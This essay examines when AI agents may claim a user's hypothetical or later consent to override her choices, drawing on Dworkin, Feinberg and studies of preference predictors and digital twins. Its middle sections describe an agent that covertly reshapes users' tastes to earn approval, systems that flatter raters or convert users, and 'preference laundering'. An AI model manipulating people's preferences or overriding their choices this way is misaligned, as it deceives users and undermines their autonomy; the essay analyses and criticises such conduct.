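Dworkin begins with Odysseus, who gave real consent when he ordered his crew to ignore his later orders. He then asks whether anything similar could justify laws that nobody specifically requested. Because people know that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or carried away, Dworkin thinks it would be prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies" against their own worst decisions. They would agree to let elected representatives sometimes protect them from themselves, without approving each measure in advance. He admits that this comes close to signing a blank check, so he tries to work out what fully rational people would allow.

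They might want the state to protect goods such as health, which people need whatever else they want. But a Christian Scientist may care more about refusing a transfusion than about staying alive, so even health doesn't always come first. Dworkin then describes three kinds of decision against which rational people might want protection:

- Decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and hard to reverse, especially if they damage the ability to make later choices. Taking an addictive drug is his main example. Someone who loves games may also find it hard to give up chess, but chess doesn't put a whole way of life at risk.
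- Decisions made under extreme psychological or social pressure, as many suicides are. Dworkin thinks rational people would reject an absolute ban on suicide but accept a waiting period. He imagines a board with two members, a psychologist and someone the applicant picks. The applicant would have to talk to the board but would not need its approval.
- Decisions whose dangers the person doesn't understand or doesn't take seriously enough. A smoker who doesn't know the facts needs information. One who knows them and wants to quit, but can't, may need help carrying out his own wish. A third smoker knows the facts but gives them too little weight because the illness is decades away.

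The third smoker is the difficult case. Dworkin concedes that stopping him imposes something he doesn't now want, and says that whoever stops him must show that an accurate accounting would change his mind. What the restriction takes away also matters. Having to wear a seat belt hardly affects the use or enjoyment of a car, but a ban on mountaineering could deprive a climber of something central to who he is.

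Because rational people also know how ignorant and ill-willed lawmakers can be, Dworkin adds two limits. First, the authorities carry a heavy burden of proof. They must raise the matter, say exactly what harm they expect and how likely it is, and support this with strong evidence. He adapts a saying about criminal trials: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." Second, the authorities must use the least restrictive alternative, even if it is much more expensive or inconvenient.

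These limits would restrict an AI agent more than they restrict a legislature, which can't talk to every smoker. If a warning is enough to protect the user, the agent is not permitted to do more. Dworkin's waiting period might support a short hold when the user seems to be under extreme pressure.

The word "insurance" makes the argument sound more like consent than it is. An insurer can't bill a household that never bought a policy just because a sensible household would have bought one. Dworkin's argument works better as a test of which paternalistic rules are reasonable, and some rules that pass it, such as those for the third smoker, may be hard paternalism.

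His starting point, that everyone is sometimes irrational, is also very general. Fernández Núñez (2025), in *Paternalistic Interventions*, argues that a justified intervention always depends on a particular flaw in how the person deliberated, and that treating people in general as vulnerable would justify far too many interventions. The fact that people are sometimes irrational may be a good reason to have a policy for those occasions, but it isn't evidence that a person is being irrational on a particular occasion.

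### The "real will"

Dworkin attributes a much stronger claim to idealist philosophers. They hold that adults, like children, often lack the knowledge or self-control to do what they would do if they were fully rational. People who force them to do it are carrying out their "real will", and so are not interfering with their freedom at all. Dworkin thinks Isaiah Berlin exposed the dangers of this argument well enough in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, and sees nothing to gain from disguising "the real nature of the interferences with liberty".

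Under the insurance argument, a restriction at least counts as a restriction, so whoever imposes it has to justify it. A real-will theorist doesn't have to, because on that view the restriction is the person's own decision. If an agent blocks the calm user's transfer and its developer tells her that this was her real decision, she can't even complain that the agent overruled her.

Feinberg is harsher in *Harm to Self*, where he calls hypothetical rational consent "a sham and an outrage" when it replaces the explicit choice of a competent person who is merely foolish or reckless. He writes that if only reasonable consent counted, people in foolish marriages might learn to their amazement that they had never consented to marry.

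Feinberg finds a milder version of the problem in Rawls's imagined agreement, whose parties don't know their own traits or circumstances. Rawls says they would want protection in case they turned out to be children, seriously injured or intellectually disabled. Feinberg agrees, because someone has to decide for people who can't. But Rawls also says they would want penalties to keep them from "foolish actions", which people can do voluntarily. Forbidding voluntary actions for people's own good is hard paternalism, unless one adds that foolish consent isn't consent. Feinberg doubts that Rawls would add this, because he thinks Rawls has too much common sense.

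Feinberg still accepts appeals to a more rational self's consent in some cases. A guardian may have to ask what an incompetent person would choose if she were minimally rational and aware of her own wants. If a competent person can't be reached but is known to be prudent, what a prudent person would choose is some evidence of what she would say.

### Where the imagined person stops being the user

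Developers can idealize a user a little or a lot. The table puts five imagined changes in order, from the smallest to the largest.

| Imagined change | How to check the prediction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| She is awake | Wake her, or wait | There may be no time |
| She knows the facts | Tell her | "The facts" may come to include how she will feel later |
| She is calm | Ask again in the morning | She may value acting on excitement |
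| Her preferences are consistent | Point out the conflict and let her resolve it | She could resolve it in several ways |
| Her values are correct | None that depends on her | Someone else has to say what is correct |

Someone can actually make the first three changes, or wait for them to happen, and then ask the user what she wants. If the prediction was wrong, she will say so.

The requirement that a person be informed can expand to include knowing how she will later judge her choice. Dworkin discusses a driver who knows the accident figures but insists that the nuisance of fastening a seat belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin suspects that after a bad crash the driver would admit that the nuisance hadn't been so great, and in that sense he too is wrong about the consequences of what he does. But Dworkin notices that "consequences" now means how the driver will judge what happens, rather than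 what will happen. A developer who counts future regret among the facts a user is missing has made the same change.

Requiring the imagined person to be consistent usually makes her someone other than the user, because the user's own attitudes no longer determine what she would say. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, make this point against a common method in behavioral economics, which studies how people's choices depart from standard models of rationality. When people choose inconsistently, economists who use this method treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. Nobody has described this agent's psychology, and the economists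 simply assume that it is rational.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and named the prices at which they would sell it back, while others named the prices at which they would choose money over a mug. Both groups faced the same choice, since everyone would leave with either a mug or some money. But the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers, apparently because a loss feels bigger than an equal gain. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

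A second example is about risk, which makes it more useful for the transfer case. People consider two pairs of gambles:

| | Safer gamble | Bolder gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Pair 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Many people take the safer gamble in pair 1 and the bolder one in pair 2, which is inconsistent under the standard theory of rational choice. In each pair, the two gambles share an 89% chance of the same result, which is $500,000 in pair 1 and nothing in pair 2. Under the theory, whatever the options have in common shouldn't affect the choice. Without that shared part, both pairs offer the same choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. The theory therefore permits choosing the safer gamble both times or the bolder one both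 times, but not switching between them.

Suppose the user keeps most of her savings in government bonds but also wants to put $40,000 into a long-shot investment, and an agent finds these choices inconsistent. The agent could make them consistent by blocking the transfer, or by selling the bonds and putting everything into the long shot. A developer who says that her rational self would refuse the transfer has chosen the cautious way to resolve the inconsistency, but the user might have chosen the bold one.

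Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. If two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who pays more has almost certainly made a mistake. But there is no objective ranking of apples and chocolate bars, or of safety and excitement, as there is of prices.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that economists can do without the inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons. This may answer the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't help an agent that has to choose between two coherent sets of attitudes. A measure of welfare also doesn't by itself justify intervention. The philosopher Daniel Hausman endorses purified preferences for measuring welfare but has serious reservations about nudging people toward them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016)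 later acknowledged in *On the Econ within* that he doesn't fully endorse the approach.

### Values the person could come to recognize

Someone who wants to correct a user's values may still claim to be correcting them by the user's own standards. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe tries to say when this is true. He describes Mr. R., a 42-year-old father of three who is paralyzed from the neck down after a riding accident. A few days after the accident, Mr. R. asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator. His mind is unimpaired. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life with her and the children. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse because Mr. R. isn't himself.

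Ben-Moshe asks two questions about such a case. The first is whether the values that count against the person's choice are the person's own. If a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because most people think the patient's religion is mistaken, the values are other people's, and the paternalism is external. The intern relies on values that Mr. R. has long lived by, so the paternalism is internal in this respect. Ben-Moshe would also call it internal if the values were those of an "ideal self", by which he means only the present self with a fuller imagination or more coherent judgments.

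Paternalism can also be internal or external depending on whether the person could come to accept the authority of those values by thinking them over. If he could do so only after something like a conversion, or not at all, the paternalism is external in this respect, even if the values are in some sense his own. Ben-Moshe thinks paternalism is easiest to justify when it is internal in both respects.

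The test of deliberation can show that the intervener is wrong. Ben-Moshe says that if Mr. R. talks the matter through over a long period and still wants to die, the doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. Insisting otherwise, he says, can at some point become "mere bluff". To prevent that, he wants doctors to keep explaining to people who can hold them accountable why they think the patient could still come to agree.

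Mr. R.'s case is still open to doubt. He made the earlier statement when he was healthy, before he knew what paralysis was like, and he didn't ask anyone to overrule him if he changed his mind. A person may also have outgrown his long-standing values. Even if the intern is right about Mr. R.'s values, refusing his request is hard paternalism in Feinberg's sense, unless shock has made the choice not voluntary enough for a decision about death. Calling the refusal internal makes it less alien to him, but the decision is still not his, and on Enoch's account the refusal still violates his sovereignty, his right to the last say.

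In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious form of idealization, in which a very powerful AI would aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, so far as their wishes would then agree. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole and doesn't settle whether to hold one woman's transfer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, class it with methods that use one "privileged" set of preferences as the standard for judging everything. Somebody still has to decide which set is right. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people may aspire to states of mind they can't reach. If so, nobody could check the extrapolation by asking the improved person, and Ben-Moshe's test of deliberation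 might fail too.

### The parent's wager

Later approval seems to avoid these problems because a real person will give it. Dworkin introduces the idea with children. Parents may restrict a child who can't yet put off a pleasure or understand a danger, but he thinks this power has a moral limit. The parent is betting that the child will eventually see that the restrictions were wise. Dworkin calls this future-oriented consent because it depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what she welcomes now.

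Feinberg denies that later approval is consent. His example is a man who rapes a woman and is awaiting trial when she falls in love with him and drops the charges. She says that she would have consented if she had known him then as she knows him now. Feinberg answers that the man raped her and that nothing she feels months later can change that. She can forgive him, but forgiving him presupposes that he wronged her.

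Feinberg also finds a wager on later approval an odd basis for a justification. If an intervention is right only when the person later approves, nobody can know whether it was right until then. Two people could intervene in the same way on the same evidence, and one would have violated someone's autonomy because that person never approved. Feinberg prefers dispositional consent, because someone who infers it carefully may have acted well even if the inference proves wrong.

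Small children often have no settled disposition to infer. Feinberg therefore thinks parents must act in what they take to be the child's interests and hope she will later welcome it, or at least forgive them. But he points out that parents have an advantage, because their decisions help form the person who will judge them. A girl whose parents make her practice the piano for ten years may be grateful at twenty, partly because the practice made her someone who loves the piano.

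Parents can hardly avoid influencing what a child will value as an adult, because any way of raising her will affect it. An AI agent has no such excuse with an adult, who already has her own values by which to judge it.

In a passage that Fernández Núñez places at the head of his article, Rawls allows intervention only when there is an evident failure or absence of reason and will. The intervention must also be guided by justice and by what is known of the person's more permanent aims, or by an account of the goods that everyone needs. He adds that paternalistic principles must not license "assaults on one's convictions and character" just because the person would consent to them later. By that standard, brainwashing is no more justified when it succeeds and leaves the person grateful than when it fails.

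### When the intervention produces the approval

A developer could easily build this mistake into a system, as an invented example shows. The developer of an investment app wants to protect users who enjoy very risky trades. The app's AI agent can explain the danger clearly and leave the decision to them, or it can reshape their tastes over several months by praising every cautious choice, answering coolly when they mention a gamble, and filling their news with stories about thrift. Three months later, the developer asks users whether they are glad the agent did this. Among users who got the explanation, 600 of every 1,000 say yes, compared with 950 of every 1,000 whose tastes the agent reshaped.

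If a developer trains an agent to maximize later approval, the agent will learn to reshape people's tastes, because reshaping them gets 95% approval and explaining gets 60%. It can do this without lying or hostility. As it gets better at changing what people want, its record of respecting their wishes will look better too.

The developer could survey a comparison group to measure how much of the approval the agent itself produced. These users would learn the same facts about risky trading and read an honest description of both methods, without the agent using either method on them. Suppose 55% of them approve of the explanation and 20% approve of the reshaping. Using the explanation then raised approval of it by only 5 percentage points, while using the reshaping raised approval of it by 75.

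A small penalty for the objections of the comparison group would not be enough to change what the agent learns. In that group, 45% object to the explanation and 80% object to the reshaping. Let *c* be how much one of their objections counts against one later approval. The explanation then scores 60 − 45*c* and the reshaping scores 95 − 80*c*. The reshaping wins whenever

95 − 80*c* > 60 − 45*c*,

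which simplifies to *c* < 1. In this example, an objection from someone whose tastes the agent hasn't touched must count for more than an approval from someone whose tastes it has.

The survey could also mislead by leaving out users who quit. If 200 of the 1,000 users had quit in disgust and 760 of the remaining 800 approved, the developer would still see 95% approval, even though only 76% of the original users approved.

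Language models may steer people even when nobody intends it. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, on subjects from public policy to software design, and reports in its subtitle that language models "covertly steer advice toward their own opinions". The same models could argue either side of a question at close to full strength, with almost no trace of their own view, so a developer who tested only that ability could miss the problem. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites evidence that opinionated writing assistants change both the views people express in their texts and the attitudes they hold afterwards. These findings don't show that an assistant can turn gamblers into savers, but they make it unsafe to assume that a user's later opinion of her assistant is independent of what the assistant did.

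Commercial pressure adds to the problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for when a system gradually shifts its users' wants toward what suits the company and then satisfies those wants. By then each request is the user's own, so a record of granted requests would make the system look respectful of its users.

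### AI for people whose preferences change

AI researchers have studied the same problem mathematically. The usual model of a system that learns by reward treats the reward as fixed, so it assumes that people always want the same things. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues proposed a model in which a person's state of mind can change and the AI's actions can change it. Each state of mind, θ, comes with its own way of evaluating what the AI does. Write *r*(θ, *t*) for how highly a person in state θ rates what happens at step *t*. One natural goal is to please her at every moment, by maximizing

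*r*(θ₁, 1) + *r*(θ₂, 2) + … + *r*(θₙ, *n*),

where θ₁ is her state of mind at step 1, and so on. Future-oriented consent corresponds to a different goal, which uses only her state of mind at the end, θₑ, to judge everything that came before:

*r*(θₑ, 1) + *r*(θₑ, 2) + … + *r*(θₑ, *n*).

The paper's example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would become a believer if a system showed him some. He now rates being shown them at −100, but once converted he would rate each further showing at +100. A system whose goal is to please him at every moment loses 100 points on the first showing but has a net gain of 100 after the third. A system whose goal is to please him only in his final judgment has a reason to convert him even if it has only one step, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. The paper therefore says that this second goal gives the system "carte blanche"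 to influence people.

In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her does. The later Alice eats badly and feels content, but the Alice who asked for help would be horrified.

Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles judging by the final state, because raters compare answers after reading them. An answer can earn a good rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information, as well as by being right. The effect on any one rater may be tiny, but as in the investment app's survey, people give their judgment after they have been influenced.

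### Remedies and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals for such a system, and each has a serious weakness:

| Whose judgment the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It may pay to make her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The system may influence her without limit |
| The person's at the start | The system may prevent real changes of mind |
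| Hers as it would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| Hers at each moment, so long as the AI never alters how her preferences develop | Often the AI may do almost nothing |
| Hers about the next step only | Some harmful influence works in one step, and the AI becomes less capable |
| That of one chosen, "correct" state of mind | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still lead her away from it |
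| That of every state of mind she could reach, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Judging an intervention by the person's original wishes can commit an AI to wishes the person would later reject, even though it seems to solve the problem of manufactured approval. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts talking to a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that served his wishes at that time would encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. They also adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

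Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. A system optimized only for the next click has no incentive to spend weeks converting Bob, but it does have one to offer clickbait, which pleases people at first and loses their trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The last goal in the table, one of two that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is very cautious. It lets the system influence a person only if every version of her that could result would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no AI. This would rule out reshaping the investors' tastes, since the original investors object, but it could also rule out the explanation. Four in ten users weren't glad of the explanation afterwards. If they wish the agent had kept quiet, it would have to leave them alone, and if it can't tell beforehand who they are, it couldn't warn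 anyone. A rule that forbids a truthful warning because some people would rather not have heard it is too restrictive, even though it protects them from manipulation.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) combine later approval with other conditions. They hold that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so developers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They require that the person, judging from her final preferences, doesn't reject what happened. On its own, that condition would let the investment app reshape its users' tastes. They therefore also limit how far the system may move her preferences from where they would otherwise have gone, and how much it may put her immediate wants in conflict with her deeper values. The system also may not increase her factual errors, and it must keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

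The limit on influence is the most relevant of these to manufactured approval, but a measure of distance doesn't distinguish persuasion from conditioning. For example, a user's taste for caution might be scored from 0 to 100 each day for 100 days. A good explanation moves it 20 points on the first day, and it stays there. Reshaping moves it 0.3 points a day, or 30 points in total. Kanwal and Tran add up the distance at each step. If her taste would otherwise have stayed the same, the explanation uses 20 × 100 = 2,000 units of the influence budget, and the reshaping uses 0.3 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,515. A budget of 1,800 would rule out the explanation but allow the reshaping.

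Kanwal and Tran also cap the distance at any one time. A cap of 25 would block the reshaping and allow the explanation, but only because the reshaping moved her further. If an honest argument had moved her 30 points and flattery 20, the same cap would have blocked the argument. The ban on increasing factual error doesn't solve this problem either, since an agent can change what people enjoy without telling them anything false.

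They leave open the size of these limits and the baseline, meaning the course her preferences would otherwise have taken. They suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. For someone with an addiction, they say, it is not enough to compare the system's effects with what would happen without intervention, because her preferences may already be on a harmful course. But then somebody has to say which course would be better, and that again requires choosing a "correct" self.

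Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by limiting what the agent does before it asks for approval. Holding a tired user's money until morning gives her time to sleep and does little to change what she values. If she says the next day that she is glad of the hold, that is fairly good evidence that such holds serve people like her. The developer can use that evidence to improve the agent, but it doesn't show that she consented to the hold beforehand. Even if 85% of users are glad, the other 15% can still complain that the agent held their money without their consent.

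Asking people beforehand what kinds of influence they accept would also help. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively tries to influence its users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. Others may welcome it for a particular purpose. A gambler, for example, may want his assistant to make betting seem less exciting. If he asks for this while thinking clearly, the assistant may try to change his tastes without waiting for his later self to approve.

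## How well an AI can predict what a person would agree to

A developer who claims that a user would have agreed to an intervention is making a prediction about a particular person. Medical researchers have long tested such predictions, because when a patient is unconscious, a surrogate, usually a relative, has to work out which treatments the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. Testing how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices helps only with the factual question.

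### How often relatives are right

A classic 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined emergencies, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time (*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*). They did not do significantly better if the patient had chosen them or had talked to them about treatment. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reported a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

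Whether 68% is good depends on two baselines. One is the score from predicting the most common answer for everybody, which requires no knowledge of the individual. The other is how often people repeat their answers when asked again, which sets a practical ceiling. In medicine, that ceiling is well below 100%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

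*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* shows why the first baseline matters. In the study, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered hypothetical strokes. The surrogates correctly predicted 96% of the patients' choices between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.18.

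### Predictors of patients' preferences

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the statistical patient preference predictor that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values, experiences and choices in imagined medical scenarios. A model would then use a patient's characteristics to estimate how likely she is to want a particular treatment.

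Ten years later, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would be a language model further trained on text from or about the patient, such as her emails. At the time, nobody had formally tested one.

The first working predictor based on machine learning followed in 2025. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) note the irony that two critics of their proposal helped to build the predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on aging to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used what a health record would probably contain, and a third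 also used richer information about preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. How impressive this is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 70% did, always predicting yes would have been almost as accurate.

Language models reach similar scores on simpler tests. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested the older model GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose choices were generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In the group's May 2026 paper, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, accuracy on 605 synthetic kidney patients rose from 75.5% after one earlier choice to 80.0% after five. These results show that a language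 model can pick up a pattern from a few examples, but real patients may not choose as consistently as synthetic ones.

NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from Singapore, reports the highest figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The prototype learns a person's priorities by taking her through medical scenarios. It is also meant to help people think, and it shows them which of their values led to each suggestion, so some of the agreement may come from people adopting its suggestions, as with the users in the last section whose later approval the AI had produced.

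### Digital twins

Outside medicine, researchers build "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person using detailed information about her. The most successful are those in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys. The twins then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When predicting an answer, a twin could not see the person's answer to that question or to any that overlapped with it.

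Twins given both the interview and the surveys were right 72.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, and the participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. The twins therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency. Twins given only demographic facts were right 60.4% of the time, barely better than guessing the most common answer.

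But the interviews didn't help with decisions about money. In five economic games with real stakes, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, the twins' choices differed from people's by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21. These results weaken the case for using a twin to decide what to do about a $40,000 transfer.

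Other twins have been much less informative about individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions. They gave partial credit for near misses, so predicting 6 when someone answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%, but the same language model scored 73.4% without any information about the person, and random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's was about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

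Digital twins can even reproduce an effect across a group without predicting how its members differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 classic experiments on judgment. In one, people's choices depended on whether the wording stressed gains or losses, and the twins showed an effect of roughly the same size. But the twins could barely predict which people would differ from their group's average (the correlation was 0.003). The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

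The research closest to the question of consent is *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026), which tested how well nine language models could predict 1,000 people's answers to questions about sharing data, for example with chatbots and AI agents. The models were given information about each person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, and in some cases their demographics. The best model was right only 40.4% of the time, on questions that mostly had four or five possible answers. People's stated attitudes were often not the best guide, because many people share data that they say they worry about. If a user says "security matters most to me", an agent should likewise be careful about inferring that the user would agree to have a payment stopped.

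In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models predicted people's answers to political questions from their other survey answers. The best of them did a little better than always guessing the most common answer, but worse than a conventional statistical model, which scored 58.3% after training on about 960 other people's answers.

| Source | What it predicted | Accuracy | Most common answer | People's own consistency |
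|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Social attitudes | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
| *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* | Political answers | 52.1% | 46.6% | – |
| *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* | Accepting a stroke drug (human surrogates) | 96% | 97.5% | – |

The surrogates had the highest accuracy, but they did worse than a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have. Park and colleagues' twins, which drew on two hours of interview, improved most over always guessing the most common answer.

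### Inferring motives from behavior

An AI agent can also watch what its user does, and some researchers try to infer her reasons from that. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, describe a method with five steps:

1. The system divides its records, such as chat logs or screenshots, into sessions. A session might be one conversation or one day of computer use.
2. A language model writes factual observations about each session. In their example, Amy asks a chatbot to make her academic paper more theoretical, then rejects the new draft as pretentious.
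3. A reasoning model groups observations that conflict with one another or form a pattern. The same observation can go into several groups.
4. For each group, the model writes an "insight", which is a short guess about the user's motive, and links it to the evidence.
5. The model then groups the insights in the same way and writes broader ones, so that the final guesses can draw on many sessions.

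On a scale from −3 to 3, the insights averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method. For accuracy, they averaged 1.30 and the earlier method 1.72. The researchers also observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and had an agent propose actions based on the insights. Participants rated these actions as better at meeting their underlying needs than actions proposed by an agent without the insights.

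An AI agent can correctly understand someone's motives and still not know what she would consent to. Suppose the agent works out that a user wants a risky investment because her brother got rich from one and she feels left behind. She may know this about herself and still want to invest. The insight might help the agent raise the subject tactfully, but the agent still wouldn't know whether she would agree to a hold on her money. The agent's later inferences also build on its earlier guesses, so one misreading can affect several conclusions.

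### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose a developer wants its agent to hold large payments until morning, and 800 of its 1,000 users would consent. A system that always predicts consent would be right about 80% of them, which is better than the surrogates in the 2006 review, but wrong about all 200 who would refuse. Requiring consent makes a difference for those 200, since the others would have said yes anyway.

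Now compare a system that examines each user and makes more mistakes overall:

| | Right about the 800 who would consent | Right about the 200 who would refuse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes consent | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| Examines each user | 620 | 140 | 76% |

The less accurate system overrides 60 people who would refuse, instead of 200. In return, it fails to protect 180 people who would have welcomed the hold. Let *k* be how many times worse it is to override a refusal than to withhold a welcome protection. Always assuming consent then costs 200*k*, and examining each user costs 60*k* + 180. Examining them is better if

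200*k* > 60*k* + 180,

which means that *k* must be more than about 1.3. Average accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, which sets *k* at 1. It therefore favors the wrong system for a developer who thinks that overriding a refusal is, say, twice as bad.

Real predictors sometimes behave much like the system that always assumes consent. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) found that a language model gave no useful information about individuals on 40 of 133 survey questions. For some of these questions, including how people voted in the 2024 presidential election, it gave nearly the same answer for everyone.

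In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a worse example in the panel that Peng and colleagues later used. Their twins scored 71.7% overall, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for people's own repeated answers. One question was about a vaccine that kills 5% of the people who take it but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. Even if all of those twins represented people who refused, the twins missed about 41 of every 45 refusals.

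This error is more dangerous than random noise because it tends toward the more rational choice. In another of their experiments, the twins always picked the strategy with the best odds, while only about 30% of people did. Park and colleagues' twins were also closer than people to the choice that earned the most money, and the interviews didn't correct this. A twin that is more calculating than the person it imitates may agree to a sensible precaution that she would reject. Its developer would then report idealized consent, meaning what a more rational person would say, in the belief that this user would say the same.

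A better test would measure both the share of real refusals that a system recognizes and the share of people it treats as consenting who would in fact refuse. The system that always assumes consent recognizes none of the refusals and is wrong about 20% of the people it treats as consenting. The system that examines each user recognizes 70% of the refusals and is wrong about 60 of the 680 people it treats as consenting, or about 9%. Even that falls short of the overwhelmingly strong evidence that Feinberg wanted before anyone relies on dispositional consent. The developer should check both figures separately for different groups of users, because the mistakes may fall mostly on people with unusual values.

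Good calibration isn't enough either. A system is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives an 80% chance of consenting, 80% would consent. If 800 of 1,000 users would consent, a system that gives every user an 80% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it can't identify the 200 who wouldn't.

The developer also has to test the system on people in the situation where the agent would act. Most users may say in a survey that they like payment holds, but the agent would apply them to people who have just ordered a payment. If only 300 of every 1,000 people in that position would agree to a hold, a system that always assumes consent would be 30% accurate, however accurate it was for the people surveyed.

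### Whether other people's data can respect this person's autonomy

Even if a statistical predictor did well on all these tests, critics would still object that it relies on the wrong kind of information. They argue that a patient's treatment should reflect her own values, not the habits of people who share her age, race or income. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, count this reliance on "impersonal" information among the prominent objections to AI predictors. For example, two widows of the same age, from the same town and church, would get the same prediction even if they had opposite views about dying.

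Earp and colleagues proposed the personalized predictor partly to answer this objection. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* replies that if a patient wrote in her emails what she wanted, her family can read them, and if she didn't, it is hard to see how a model trained on those emails could predict her wishes.

The dilemma leaves out indirect evidence. Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained explicit answers to only about one survey question in ten, but gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. A family reading thousands of messages could easily miss such clues.

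However, this inference relies on information about other people, namely that full-time students often don't have jobs. A wife who predicts what her husband would want also draws on what she knows about people in general. If using any impersonal information were disrespectful, nobody could respectfully predict what someone else would want. The objection is more convincing if it is only against letting group membership outweigh what is known about the individual.

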